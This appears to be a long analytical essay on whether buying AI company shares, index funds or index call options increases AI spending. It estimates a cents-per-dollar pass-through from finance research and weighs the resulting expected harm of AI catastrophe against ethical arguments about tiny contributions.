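Halstead argued that there must be a tipping point somewhere, because an industry in which nobody would invest could not exist. The formula has no sudden threshold, but the ratio A/B rises slowly at first and then steeply. For AI companies with the lower correlation, the cost of capital rises by 1.3 basis points when abstainers' share of wealth goes from 0 to 2 percent, and by about 29 when it goes from 78 to 80 percent. A single objector's refusal matters much more when most other investors have already refused, because few people remain to take the shares.

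*The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015) explains why even a large effect could fade. It considers two companies with equally good prospects, one of which causes harm that some investors refuse to profit from. If half of all investors refuse and the two companies' payouts are unrelated, the harmful company's shares are about 14 percent cheaper than the other's, using the paper's formula and illustrative risk levels. If the payouts have a correlation of 0.925, the shares are only about 2 percent cheaper. Investors who buy them get the same expected payout for less money, so they earn higher returns. Their share of the economy's wealth gradually grows, which shrinks the discount. In the paper's simulation over many periods, which started with equal wealth on each side, the share held by investors who refuse approached zero.

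Objectors' share of total wealth will shrink very slowly if the discount is small. An extra annual return of about a hundredth of a percentage point on 30 percent of a portfolio would take centuries to make a noticeable difference. An AI boom would shrink their share much faster. If AI stocks doubled while other prices stayed the same, people who held the whole market would gain 30 percent, and objectors who had owned 2 percent of all wealth would own about 1.5 percent.

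### Evidence that prices respond more strongly

All these calculations assume that investors will readily exchange one kind of share for another when offered a small discount. The usual models of the stock market assume something similar about shares and bonds. Koijen pointed out in *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (2022) that, in those models, a government fund that bought a tenth of the American stock market would raise prices by less than 1 percent.

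Gabaix and Koijen (2023) argue in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* that this is far too low. They estimate that when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, the stock market's total value rises by about $5.

Their explanation is that many funds have rules about what to hold. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market and must keep 80 percent of its money in shares and the rest in bonds. It has $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. A saver sells a $1 bond and puts the money into the fund, which tries to spend 80 cents of it on shares. There are no other shares to buy, so the share price rises. That makes the fund richer, so it needs still more in shares to stay at 80 percent. The price stops rising when the shares are worth $84, which is 80 percent of the fund's new total of $105. The 80 cents meant for shares has raised their value by $4, five times as much.

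In real markets, other investors could sell when prices rise, but Gabaix and Koijen found few that were both large enough and willing to do so. Hedge funds, which can invest almost however they like, hold less than 5 percent of the stock market and tend to sell in bad times. Pension and investment funds keep their proportions of shares and bonds fairly stable.

To measure the effect, Gabaix and Koijen looked for times when a large institution or group of investors bought or sold for reasons of its own, and estimated how the market responded. Their main data run from 1993 to 2018. The method depends on separating those reasons from economic news that affects everyone, which is difficult, and many economists would not expect the result. Before publishing, Gabaix and Koijen asked economists how much the value of the American stock market would change if a fund permanently moved $1 billion from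 bonds to shares. The median answer was zero both in a Twitter survey with 192 replies and in a survey of 102 participants in an online finance seminar. Other researchers have since used dividend payments in the United States and restrictions on new listings in China to estimate that each dollar moved into shares raises the value of the whole market by about $1.50 to $6.50.

An objector may instead sell one company's shares, such as Microsoft's, and buy another's. Most of the studies of such switches that Gabaix and Koijen collected put the multiplier near 1, meaning that buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises its share price by about 1 percent. Estimates from index changes range from 0.3 to 2.5. When investors bought whole groups of similar shares, such as those of small companies, the multiplier was again about 5.

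| Purchase | Rise in market value for each $1 |
|---|---|
| One company, in standard theory | Almost nothing |
| AI companies as a group, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula | 3 to 8 cents |
| One company, most measurements | About $1 |
| A group of similar companies, measured | About $5 |
| The whole market, Gabaix and Koijen | About $5 |

The formula and the measurements for groups of companies differ by a factor of sixty or more. Nobody has measured the multiplier for AI companies, and researchers grouped the companies they studied by features such as size and how cheap their shares were.

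Berk and van Binsbergen examined companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible American companies, tracked by the world's largest social index fund, and found little effect on share prices. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites their work as a reason to doubt that investors can help good companies grow by making capital cheaper. But even the largest such fund may own only a small part of each company. If it buys a tenth of 1 percent of a company's shares and the multiplier is 1, the price rises by a tenth of 1 percent, which would be too small to distinguish from daily price changes. The finding shows that funds of this size matter little to a company, but not how much each dollar moves the price.

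### Do index funds help the largest companies most?

Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2025) argue in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* that buying an index fund raises the share prices of the largest companies by a larger percentage than those of smaller ones, even though the fund splits each dollar in proportion to companies' market value.

Suppose a very large company is popular with the public but overpriced in the view of professionals, who hold less of it than the index does or bet that its price will fall. When savers move money from professional managers to index funds, the funds buy the company in proportion to its weight in the index, and professionals can supply the shares by betting more heavily against it. With a small company, this would add little to their risk, but a very large one can cause heavy losses if its price jumps, so they will increase their bets only at a higher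 price. The higher price makes the company's price swings larger in dollars, which increases the professionals' risk again and pushes the price up further.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues used quarterly data on money entering S&P 500 index funds from 1996 to 2020. The largest companies in the index outperformed it in quarters when inflows were large. They found no such pattern in an index of small companies, as their theory predicts. Klement, who writes an investing newsletter, reports that the flows averaged only 0.05 percent of the American market's value a quarter, while the largest companies gained about 0.3 percent a quarter relative to the rest. That adds up to about 30 percent over a hundred quarters. In a 2023 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues had estimated that passive investing made the 50 largest American companies rise 30 percent more than the market, but the abstract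 of the 2025 version no longer gives that figure.

A comparison within the same quarter leaves some doubt about the cause, since savers may put more money into S&P 500 funds because the index's largest companies are doing well. But if the theory is right, a dollar in an S&P 500 fund helps those companies more than their weight in the fund suggests. This matters to an objector because several of them, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, are also the largest builders and suppliers of AI.

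### How long does the effect last?

A company gains from a higher share price only if it uses it, for example by selling shares or borrowing, before the price falls back. Estimates of how long that takes vary widely. The gains from joining the S&P 500 seem to disappear within about six months. Gabaix and Koijen cite a study by Lou in which prices took six to nine quarters to return after mutual funds bought shares, and another in which the prices of groups of similar shares took two to three years. They think the effect on the whole market lasts as long as the money stays in shares, because nothing reverses a permanent increase in demand.

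A tobacco company that pays for everything out of its sales could ignore a six-month price change. The large AI companies raised money so often in 2026 that a price change of that length would probably have overlapped with at least one sale of bonds or shares. Much of what they raised was debt, and some evidence suggests that lenders respond to moral campaigns more than shareholders do. Carpendale cites research by Cojoianu and colleagues, who found that for every 1 percent of investment money withdrawn from fossil fuels in a country, lending to fossil fuel companies there was 0.11 percent lower. This is a correlation, and the same pressures may have made both investors and lenders leave.

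### From a share sale to AI spending at Microsoft

A purchase has to change what the company spends, as well as its share price. One contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* tried to trace the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares in 2023, when they cost about $300 each, through to the company's spending. The contributor first argued that the effect on the company cannot be larger than the sum traded. If every $1,000 that investors spent on Microsoft shares made the company more than $1,000 richer, it could profit by buying its own shares, and it would keep doing so until the advantage disappeared. Another reader made the same point more directly: the most a $1 purchase can do is give Microsoft $1, which happens if the seller is Microsoft itself.

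The limit is reasonable, though it assumes that the company notices the advantage and is free to use it. A company about to sell new shares, for instance, cannot first buy its own shares to drive up the price. But the contributor expected the real effect to be far below the limit and estimated it through a series of guesses.

- Selling $300,000 of shares lowers the price by one cent for one month. The contributor thought that both figures were probably much too high.
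- Microsoft can borrow at 2 percent, and would have to pay 4 percent if its shares fell from $300 to $100. If the change is even, each cent off the share price adds 0.0001 percentage points to the interest rate.
- Microsoft has about $60 billion of debt. A price one cent lower for a whole year would therefore cost it about $60,000 in interest, and one month would cost $5,000.
- Microsoft spends about $50 billion a year, of which at most $5 billion goes to AI. A tenth of the $5,000 is $500.

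The contributor left out effects through share issuance because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued. The contributor estimated that a $300,000 sale reduced AI spending by about $500, or 0.17 cents per dollar sold.

The guess that the price would fall by one cent looks too high, as the contributor suspected. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall would remove $74 million from its value, about 250 times the amount sold. With a multiplier of 1, the price would fall by only 0.004 cents. But the guess of one month is too short if Lou's estimate of about two years is right.

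The debt figure is also out of date. A company with a steady $60 billion of debt borrows mostly to replace old loans, but Microsoft has since borrowed $25 billion in a single bond sale. If those bonds last ten years on average, the rate on the day of the sale fixes ten years of interest on the whole sum, which is equivalent to one year's interest on $250 billion. Large technology companies also now spend more than a tenth of any extra money on AI. One reader had already objected in 2023 that Microsoft might spend most of an additional dollar on AI even if it spent little of the average dollar that way. Since data centres are now a main reason for the borrowing, it is better to assume that half to all of each extra dollar goes to AI.

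| Step | 2023 estimate | With later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share price after selling $300,000 | 1 cent | 0.004 cents |
| How long it lasts | One month | Two years |
| Borrowing affected in a year | $60 billion | $250 billion |
| Cost to Microsoft | $5,000 | About $2,000 |
| Part that would have gone to AI | A tenth | A half to all |
| Reduction in AI spending | $500 | $1,000 to $2,000 |

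The result is two to four times the original, or 0.3 to 0.7 cents for each dollar sold. It still relies on the guess that a threefold fall in Microsoft's shares would double its interest rate, for which the contributor offered no evidence. It also assumes Microsoft makes one such bond sale a year and is worth the same as in 2023. If its value has risen, a $300,000 sale moves the share price by a smaller percentage, so the effect is smaller.

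### A range for the pass-through

The pass-through is the extra money an AI company spends on AI for each dollar an investor puts into its shares. For shares bought on an exchange, a reasonable central estimate is 1 cent, with a range from 0.1 to 10 cents.

The central figure comes from Zhang's estimate that an inflow of 1 percent raises a company's investment by 0.19 percent. Take a company worth $1 trillion that invests $50 billion a year, all of it in AI. An inflow of $10 billion would raise its investment by $95 million, or about 1 cent per dollar of inflow. The revised Microsoft estimate is somewhat lower, but it includes only the effect on interest, not share awards or takeovers.

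The low end is for readers who trust Berk and van Binsbergen's formula more than the measurements. Their formula gives a multiplier of 3 to 8 cents, where the Microsoft calculation uses $1, so the pass-through over two years would be well under 0.1 cents. But in their model the discount lasts as long as the objectors abstain, so the company would borrow at slightly different rates for many years, which brings the total closer to 0.1 cents. The figure would be exactly zero only if professionals reversed every small purchase before the company could raise any money, and no study has shown that they do.

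The best reason to allow a figure as high as 10 cents is Zhang's other estimate, that companies issue 24 cents in new shares for each dollar. Most of the shares that companies supply to index funds seem to be employees' pay, so companies perhaps receive 5 of the 24 cents in cash. The wages they save by paying employees in shares might bring the benefit nearer to 10 cents.

The timing of a share sale can matter as much. In November 2026 Anthropic sold new shares worth about 7 percent of the company. If a listed developer did the same, a purchase just beforehand that raised its value by $1 would bring it about 7 cents more from the sale. With a multiplier of 5, a $1 purchase would raise its value by $5 and bring it about 35 cents more, so the range is too low for the weeks before a very large share sale.

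If each dollar of AI shares bought leads to 1 cent of additional AI spending, a $1,000 purchase leads to about $10, with a range of $1 to $100. About $300 of each $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund goes into AI companies, so $1,000 put into the fund leads to about $3, with a range of 30 cents to $30. For a world fund, with about $200 in AI companies, the central estimate is $2. These are totals over the few years the price effect lasts, not yearly amounts.

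## Are futures and options cleaner than shares?

The estimates so far apply to people who buy shares, directly or through a fund. The buyer of a future or an option pays another trader, not a company, but that trader usually buys shares to cover the risk. Buying a derivative can therefore lead to the same sort of share purchases as buying an index fund.

### Futures and swaps

Suppose a saver buys a future on $100,000 worth of the S&P 500 from a dealer, a firm that makes money by trading with customers. If the index rises by 10 percent, the dealer will owe the saver roughly $10,000. To avoid that loss, the dealer borrows $100,000 and buys the shares in the index, which would gain $10,000 from the same rise. If the index falls, the saver's payment covers the dealer's loss on the shares. The dealer holds about a dollar of stock for each dollar of the contract, as an index fund would. Because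 the saver deposits only a fraction of the $100,000, a future leads to far more share buying per dollar paid than a fund does.

The price of the future includes the dealer's cost of borrowing, less the dividends that the shares pay in the meantime. If S is the level of the index, r the yearly interest rate and q the yearly dividends as a fraction of the index, a fair price for a one-year future is approximately

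F = S × (1 + r − q)

With the index at 7,400, interest at 3.5 percent and dividends at 1.3 percent, the theoretical price of a one-year future is about 7,563. The actual price is often slightly different, and traders call the gap the basis. It widens when customers want more futures than dealers can cheaply supply.

In *Beyond Basis Basics*, Hazelkorn, Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020) used the basis to study whether demand for futures affects share prices. In weekly American data, dealers took the opposite side from hedge funds and other institutions, and the basis was larger where those opposing positions were larger. When the annualized basis rose by one percentage point, share prices rose by 0.13 to 0.44 percent in the same week. Good news could explain that rise, since it makes people want both shares and futures. But a high basis also predicted lower share prices the following week, with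 some of this effect lasting for weeks or even months, which suggests temporary buying pressure rather than lasting good news.

The dealer may also lend out the shares it has bought, for a fee that helps pay for the loan. Hazelkorn and colleagues found evidence that demand for futures increases the supply of shares to borrow and lowers the fee. People mostly borrow shares to sell them and bet that the price will fall, so cheaper borrowing may encourage some selling that offsets part of the dealer's buying.

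Some index funds own no shares in their index. Instead, they sign a swap with a bank, which promises to pay the index's return in exchange for a fee or the return on other assets the fund holds. The bank is in the same position as the futures dealer, so it will normally buy the shares itself. Choosing such a fund therefore usually just shifts the purchase from the fund to the bank.

### Why an option needs a smaller hedge

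The seller of a call option loses money only if the index ends above the strike, so it does not need to hold a full dollar of stock for each dollar of the index. The amount it needs depends on delta, the change in the option's value when the index rises by one dollar. If that rise adds 10 cents to the value of a call, the seller can hedge by holding a tenth of a unit of the index.

Delta changes with the index, so the seller has to keep adjusting, buying shares after prices rise and selling them after prices fall. A five-year call with a strike of 10,000 has a delta of about 0.10 when the index is at about 5,700. If the index climbs to 6,000, delta rises to about 0.13 and the seller buys about $160 more of shares. If the index drops back, the seller sells those shares.

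### Wei Dai's call at the prices of the day

When Wei Dai described his trade in late September 2024, the S&P 500 was at about 5,700 (Lincoln Daily News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 9/25/2024*, 2024). From there, the index would have to rise by about 75 percent before his call paid anything, and by about 250 percent to reach the 20,000 in his example.

The standard model of option prices, known as Black–Scholes, gives the delta of a call as

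delta = e^(−qT) × N(d), where d = [ln(S / K) + (r − q + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

K is the strike and T is the time left in years. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d. σ is the volatility, or how widely traders expect the index to swing in a year. Nobody can observe it directly, but an option's price implies a value for it. With interest at 3.5 percent, dividends at 1.3 percent and 5.24 years to run, a price of $78 implies a volatility of about 14 percent. That makes d about −1.24 and delta about 0.10.

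The seller of one such call would therefore have bought about $580 of shares. Putting the same $78 into an index fund would have led to $78 of purchases, so the call has more than seven times the effect per dollar spent.

The comparison looks very different for a saver who wants a particular payoff. To have $10,000 when the index reaches 20,000, a fund investor would have had to invest about $2,870 in September 2024, ignoring dividends. The call gave the same payoff with a fifth as much share buying.

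Since a standard contract covers a hundred units, the choice was between a call costing $7,800, backed by about $58,000 of hedging, and a fund holding of about $287,000. A smaller saver could not buy a miniature version of this call. Cboe, the exchange that runs these options, also lists a contract a tenth of the size, but Cboe's *Changes to Available Expirations for SPX and XSP Options* (2025) extended its expirations only to December 2028, compared with December 2031 for the standard contract.

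### The hedge during a boom

The $580 figure applies only to the first day. The table follows the hedge for one unit of Wei Dai's call as the index moves along an invented path to 20,000. The path passes through the index's actual level on 2 December 2026, which was 7,401 according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). The table keeps the interest rate, dividends and volatility constant.

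| Date | Index | Delta | Shares held by the call's seller | Shares held by the fund with the same payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5,733 | 0.10 | $580 | $2,870 |
| December 2026 | 7,401 | 0.19 | $1,400 | $3,700 |
| December 2027 | 10,000 | 0.61 | $6,100 | $5,000 |
| December 2028 | 14,000 | 0.98 | $13,800 | $7,000 |
| December 2029, at expiry | 20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The fund always holds half a unit of the index. The seller of the call starts with a tenth of a unit and, on this path, holds more than half a unit once the index passes about 9,400, which is still below the level at which the call would pay anything at expiry.

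The December 2026 figure may be too low. On 20 November, options expiring in December 2029 with strikes near the index's current level implied a volatility of 19.5 percent, according to Options Analysis Suite's *S&P 500 Index (SPX) Options Chain*. At that volatility, the delta would be 0.29 and the hedge about $2,150. Calls with strikes far above the index usually imply less volatility than those near it, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

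Part of the growth in the seller's holding comes from rising prices, but the seller also buys a lot of shares. At expiry the seller has $20,000 of shares and owes the buyer $10,000. The other $10,000 repays, with interest, what the seller borrowed to buy the shares. So by the time the index reaches 20,000, the seller has spent nearly $10,000 on shares, more than three times the fund investor's single purchase of $2,870. Most of that spending happens while the index rises from 7,400 to 14,000, when an AI company would find it easy to sell new shares.

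After the call expires, the seller no longer needs its shares and can sell all $20,000 worth, unless the buyer buys another call. Those sales push prices back down, but a company that has already raised money at the higher price keeps that money.

If the boom never comes, the seller gradually sells the shares it holds as a hedge. If the index were still at 5,733 at the end of 2027, the seller would need less than $50 of shares, while the fund investor would still own $2,870.

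### When the seller buys no shares

Not every seller needs a hedge. A pension fund that already owns the index can sell calls to earn extra income. It buys no shares to do this, but it gives up any gains above an index level of 10,000. Other sellers take the risk because they think the index is very unlikely to nearly double, so they expect to keep the $78. They buy no shares either, unless the index climbs and they decide to hedge.

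Market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell options, hedge only the risk left after their trades offset each other. If one customer buys a call from a market maker and another sells it a similar call, the market maker has no risk to cover and no reason to buy shares. When an objector buys a call, the market maker buys shares only to the extent that the call adds to its net position.

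It is hard to know how often that happens with options as long as Wei Dai's. When Cboe announced some long-dated S&P 500 options, it said that asset managers, insurers and pension funds wanted them and that the market maker Optiver would help supply them, but it did not say whether those institutions mainly wanted to buy calls or to sell them. Market Briefs, a newsletter citing Cboe, reported that in one recent period purchases of calls made up 52 percent of new option positions and sales of calls 17 percent. If customers as a group buy more calls than they sell, market makers have to cover the difference. But those figures come from a time when traders were chasing a rally, and they include options of all lengths, most of which expire in far less than five years.

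It seems safer to treat $580 as the maximum the call leads to on the first day than as a typical amount. A buyer who thinks half of such calls end up with an owner of the index, or cancel against another trade, should halve that figure.

### Does hedging move share prices?

Ni, Pearson and Poteshman (2005), in *Stock price clustering on option expiration dates*, found some of the clearest evidence that options trading moves share prices. On the days when options expire, the closing prices of the underlying shares cluster around the strike prices. When an option is close to its strike and its expiry, the number of shares needed to hedge it changes very quickly as the share price moves, so traders who hedge have to buy and sell a lot. If they own more options than they have sold, their trades pull the price towards the strike. The paper estimates that this changed the return on each company's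 shares by at least 0.165 percentage points on average, or about $9 billion of market value on each expiry date.

An objector's call has years to run, so the effects of options before they expire matter more. Ni, Pearson, Poteshman and White studied these in *Does Option Trading Have a Pervasive Impact on Underlying Stock Prices?* (2021). When market makers have sold more options than they have bought, they hedge by buying shares as prices rise and selling as prices fall, which should make the swings larger. Their hedging should dampen the swings when they have bought more options than they have sold. The data fitted both predictions. An earlier version of the paper attributed about 12 percent of the average share's daily movement to hedging, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders, Nasdaq Whales Show Market-Moving Clout With Options*. The article also reported a trading firm's view that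 heavy buying of short-dated calls had affected technology shares.

These results concern the size of price swings, and they come from options on single companies. Price swings can grow without raising the share price, and it is a higher share price that lowers a company's cost of capital. The results do show that other investors do not fully absorb the hedging, so it moves prices. The argument that price effects are zero is therefore weaker here than in theory.

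Studies of call buying also have to separate the price effect of hedging from that of information. Pan and Poteshman sorted companies by their put-call ratio, which is low when traders are buying mostly calls. Shares of companies with low ratios outperformed those with high ratios by more than 0.4 percentage points the next day and more than 1 point over the following week. They attributed this to some option traders knowing things that the public does not. If so, part of the price rise after call buying would have happened anyway once the news came out. An objector who buys an index call to insure against an AI boom has no secret information, so only the price effect of the seller's hedging matters.

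SpaceX's listing in June 2026 is a more recent but less clear example. The shares opened at $150 and were 50 percent higher by the third day, when options on them began trading and the hedging started, Khaleej Times reported. Shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker that listed on the Nasdaq in July, jumped at the same stage. But traders were also buying SpaceX ahead of the index funds, so no one can tell how much of the rise came from options. SpaceX had already sold its shares at $135, so it could benefit from the rise only through later share sales or staff awards.

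### Does it matter that the call covers the whole index?

One reader replied to Wei Dai that buying his call would not help AI companies more than any others. The seller hedges with the whole index, so supermarkets and insurers gain as well. The reader added that some AI companies were private and so not in the index.

The purchases do spread this way. Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon make up about 27 percent of the S&P 500, and Nvidia alone makes up roughly 7 percent, according to an analysis from NYU Stern. At that weight, about $40 of the $580 hedge would go into Nvidia. If Wei Dai had bought calls on Nvidia instead, the seller would have put its entire hedge into Nvidia shares.

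But an objector worries about how much AI companies spend, and cheaper capital for a supermarket does little to reduce that. It would reduce it somewhat if the supermarket competed with AI companies for the same electricity or engineers, though the supermarket might equally spend the money on AI services. If Jiang and colleagues are right that index buying raises the largest companies' prices by a larger percentage, the effect is not neutral. The reply also applies equally to index funds, so it gives an objector no reason to choose a call instead.

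The private companies are also less of an exception than they were in 2024. The seller of an index call has to adjust the hedge as companies join and leave the index. If Anthropic qualifies for the S&P 500 before December 2029, sellers of Wei Dai's call will need its shares too.

### Short sales and puts

An objector can also push prices down without owning any shares. In a short sale, someone borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back later for less. Selling $1,000 of borrowed Nvidia shares puts the same pressure on the price as selling $1,000 of one's own, but the pressure reverses when the seller buys the shares back. Zhang's finding that companies respond less to money leaving than to money arriving suggests that a short sale would reduce AI spending by less than an equal purchase would raise it.

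Selling a future has the same effect indirectly. The dealer who takes the other side gains when the index rises, so it hedges by borrowing shares and selling them. Hazelkorn and colleagues found that the basis and lending fees then move the opposite way.

A put option pays its buyer if the index is below the strike at expiry. The seller loses when prices fall, so it hedges by selling shares short, and sells more as prices drop. Under the model used above, with a volatility of 19.5 percent, a put expiring in December 2029 with a strike equal to the early December 2026 index level has a delta of about −0.34. Each unit would cost about $720, and its seller would sell about $2,500 of shares short.

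A put pays in a crash, so it doesn't help someone who, like Wei Dai, wants money if AI makes the world much richer. He could instead buy the call and cancel its effect on prices by selling shares short. He would sell about $580 of the index short to offset the first day's hedge. If the index reached 20,000, he would lose about $1,400 on the short sale and keep about $8,600 of the call's $10,000.

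That cancels only the seller's purchases on the first day. To cancel the later ones, the objector would have to sell short a matching number of shares every time the seller bought more. But the seller's shares gain just enough to cover what the seller owes on the call, so the matching short sales would lose as much as the call pays.

### Cleaner by which measure?

Each dollar of AI shares bought is estimated to add 1 cent of AI spending, and the same rate gives a rough idea of the call's effect. The table applies this rate to one standard contract, assuming that the seller hedges in full and that AI companies make up 30 percent of the index. Every figure in the last column could be ten times smaller or larger.

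| Choice in September 2024 | Cost | Value if the index reaches 20,000 | Shares bought on the first day | Extra AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call contract | $7,800 | $1 million | $58,000 | $170 |
| Same money in an index fund | $7,800 | $27,000 | $7,800 | $23 |
| Fund with the same payoff | $287,000 | $1 million | $287,000 | $860 |

The call is dirtier than the fund per dollar spent, but it starts out much cleaner per dollar of payoff in a boom, and the payoff is what most objectors who buy it want. They don't need $287,000 in a fund to get it, so they can put the money they save elsewhere. If they leave that money in the index fund they already owned, the share purchases the call causes are added to those the fund causes.

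Over time, the answer depends on how likely the boom is. At expiry the seller holds a full unit if the index is above 10,000 and nothing if it is below. The price of $78 implied about a 6 percent chance of finishing above that level, so at the market's odds the seller would hold an average of 0.06 units at expiry, against the fund's half unit. Someone who buys the call because of AI presumably thinks the chance is higher. At 30 percent, the average would be 0.3 units, still less than the fund's. The call loses its advantage on this measure only if the buyer thinks the index is more likely than not to pass 10,000.

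An objector may not care about the average, though. If AI disappoints and the index stagnates, the call's seller buys few shares and soon sells them. If AI companies advance quickly and share prices soar, the seller spends nearly $1 million on shares for each contract. About $300,000 of that goes to AI companies at their present weight in the index, which would add some $3,000 to AI spending. A fund with the same payoff would have added $860 and then bought nothing more. The call therefore helps AI companies most in the future where the objector thinks they are most dangerous, which is also the only future in which the call pays.

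## How much expected harm does a tiny contribution to a catastrophic risk do?

By the estimates so far, putting $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund leads AI companies to spend about $30 more on AI, a tiny addition to the hundreds of billions of dollars they already spend each year. But the harm an objector fears is the death of everyone, and even a very small chance of that can matter a great deal. One way to compare risks is by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive causes 8 expected deaths, as many as an act that is certain to kill 8 people.

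Contributors to *Ethical AI investments?* disagreed about whether a small investor's effect matters. One thought it could be treated as zero, since selling a few shares would not move the price by even a cent. Another answered that an unlikely effect can still be large in expectation. The first accepted the point but thought the expected effect was negligible too, and worked out the $500 estimate for Microsoft to support this. The estimate supports that conclusion only if $500 of AI spending does negligible harm.

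Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, similarly argued that voting in a national election can be worthwhile because the result affects so many people, even though one vote is very unlikely to decide it. He held that we may ignore a tiny risk of a minor harm but not a tiny risk of a catastrophe.

### One calculation

A saver puts $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund. Suppose that:

- A third of the money, $3,333, goes into AI companies.
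- Each of those dollars leads to between 0.1 and 10 cents of extra AI spending. The total is then between $3.33 and $333, or about $33 at the central estimate of 1 cent.
- AI spending is $725 billion a year. This is what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.
- At that level of spending, AI has a 1 percent chance each year of killing all 8 billion people.
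- The risk rises and falls in proportion to spending.

The calculation is then

expected deaths = (extra spending / total spending) × yearly risk × population

An extra $33 of spending leads to about 0.004 expected deaths, with a range of 0.0004 to 0.04 across the different pass-through figures. The United States has about one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so the central estimate equals the expected deaths from roughly 300,000 miles of driving. This harm comes from buying the fund and does not recur each year the saver keeps it.

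Every input is an assumption. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004 |
| World fund, with a fifth in AI companies | 0.002 |
| Total AI spending of $2 trillion | 0.001 |
| Yearly risk of 0.1 percent | 0.0004 |
| Yearly risk of 10 percent | 0.04 |
| Risk rises a tenth as fast as spending | 0.0004 |

The $725 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out Anthropic, Oracle and every Chinese developer, so the true total could be higher or lower. Nobody can measure the yearly risk, and estimates among people who worry about AI differ by far more than a factor of ten. The calculation also counts only people alive now, so an objector who cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will get a much larger estimate of the harm.

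Errors in several inputs can compound. Someone who chooses a pass-through of 0.1 cents, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the slower rise in risk estimates about four millionths of a death. With the highest pass-through and a 10 percent yearly risk, the estimate is nearly 0.4 deaths.

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, the central estimate of the harm is about $37,000, which is more than the saver invested, while four millionths of a death comes to about $37. So an objector who calls the effect negligible is relying on low values for several inputs, as well as on the small size of the purchase.

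### Does more spending mean more risk?

The assumption that risk is proportional to spending is easier to judge when restated in terms of time. Suppose a year's spending buys a year's progress. An extra $33 then brings dangerous systems forward by about 0.0015 seconds. If each year of delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, because researchers and governments would be better prepared, the extra $33 would again cause 0.004 expected deaths.

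Delay might do less good than the original calculation assumes, because governments might waste the extra year and the catastrophe would only come later. Even then, the contribution would take a little time from everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, 0.0015 seconds for each of 8 billion people comes to about 13 days of life in total, compared with about 54 days in the original calculation, where 0.004 people lose perhaps 40 years each.

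It is also unclear how much extra money speeds up the work. One contributor to *Ethical AI investments?* argued in 2023 that the largest technology companies were not really short of cash. In their view, Google was probably spending as much as it effectively could, but lacked talented people and good research directions. This argument is harder to believe after the share and bond sales of 2026, since companies rarely raise hundreds of billions of dollars that they cannot use.

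Chips and electricity may be the tighter limit now. If chipmakers have already sold every chip they can produce, an extra $33 of demand mostly raises chip prices. Supply grows only later, when manufacturers respond to higher prices by building new factories. Anyone who thinks supply is the main limit should lower the estimate a good deal for the next year or two, but less over a decade.

### Other investors and other developers

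Many people defend owning shares by saying that someone else would buy them otherwise. The pass-through already accounts for this, because it is an estimate of how much more a company spends after other investors have reacted. That is why it is about 1 cent on the dollar rather than 100. Reducing the 0.004 again because others would buy the shares counts the same reaction twice.

Withholding money from a careful developer could also help a less careful one. Suppose that for each dollar the careful developer loses, a rival raises and spends an extra 50 cents. If the rival's spending is twice as dangerous per dollar, the total risk stays the same, and if it is three times as dangerous, withholding the money increases the risk.

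This worry is serious for someone deciding whether to join a private funding round but weaker for someone deciding whether to hold an index fund, because leaving the fund withdraws support from every AI company in it. Developers outside the index, such as private laboratories or companies in countries the fund does not cover, would have to fill the gap. An objector who fears those developers most has some reason to keep the fund, though nobody has estimated how much of the lost spending would move to them.

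### A billionth of the money and a billionth of the risk

In August 2026, two LessWrong users argued about the assumption of proportional risk after disagreeing over whether people who fear AI should run a contest for AI-written fiction. The critic of the contest supposed a one-in-eight chance that AI kills 8 billion people, or 1 billion expected deaths. With total investment in AI at just under $2 trillion, the critic concluded that contributing $2,000 to AI development was roughly as bad as killing a stranger.

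The other user replied that providing a billionth of the year's investment does not cause a billionth of the expected harm. When one person invests, the company raises less from others. It ends up with slightly more money, a better interest rate and less fundraising to do, and the effect on the risk is not linear. The critic thought that one person's dollar usually encourages someone else to invest another, and that the company can then borrow against the money.

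The pass-through depends partly on whether one investor's money replaces or attracts other money. For shares bought on an exchange, the measured responses are far below a dollar for each dollar invested, which supports the second user's view. The critic largely conceded this, saying that buying existing shares isn't investment in the economic sense and that ordinary savers have little direct effect. The critic may be right about private rounds, where a well-known investor can attract others.

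The relation between spending and risk could well be a curve rather than a straight line, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. A $33 contribution is so small compared with $725 billion that the curve is practically straight over that range. The expected harm depends on how steep the curve is at the present level of spending, where it could be flatter or steeper than average.

The critic argued that if all we know about an act is that it belongs to a harmful kind, we should start by expecting it to do the average amount of harm. The second user agreed but thought this proved little, because we usually know more about a particular act. Human contact spreads disease, for instance, but that is no reason to avoid hugging one's family by default. The second user expected a small index fund purchase to have a tiny effect on the share price, and the savings to free up time for safety research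 and for lobbying Congress.

### Triggers

Philosophers have examined the same starting point in more detail, often with the example of buying a chicken. The argument they are testing, applied to an investor, goes like this:

1. One person's holding makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.
2. If an act makes no difference to a harm, the harm gives no reason against the act.
3. Therefore the risk of catastrophe gives an objector no reason to avoid the holding.

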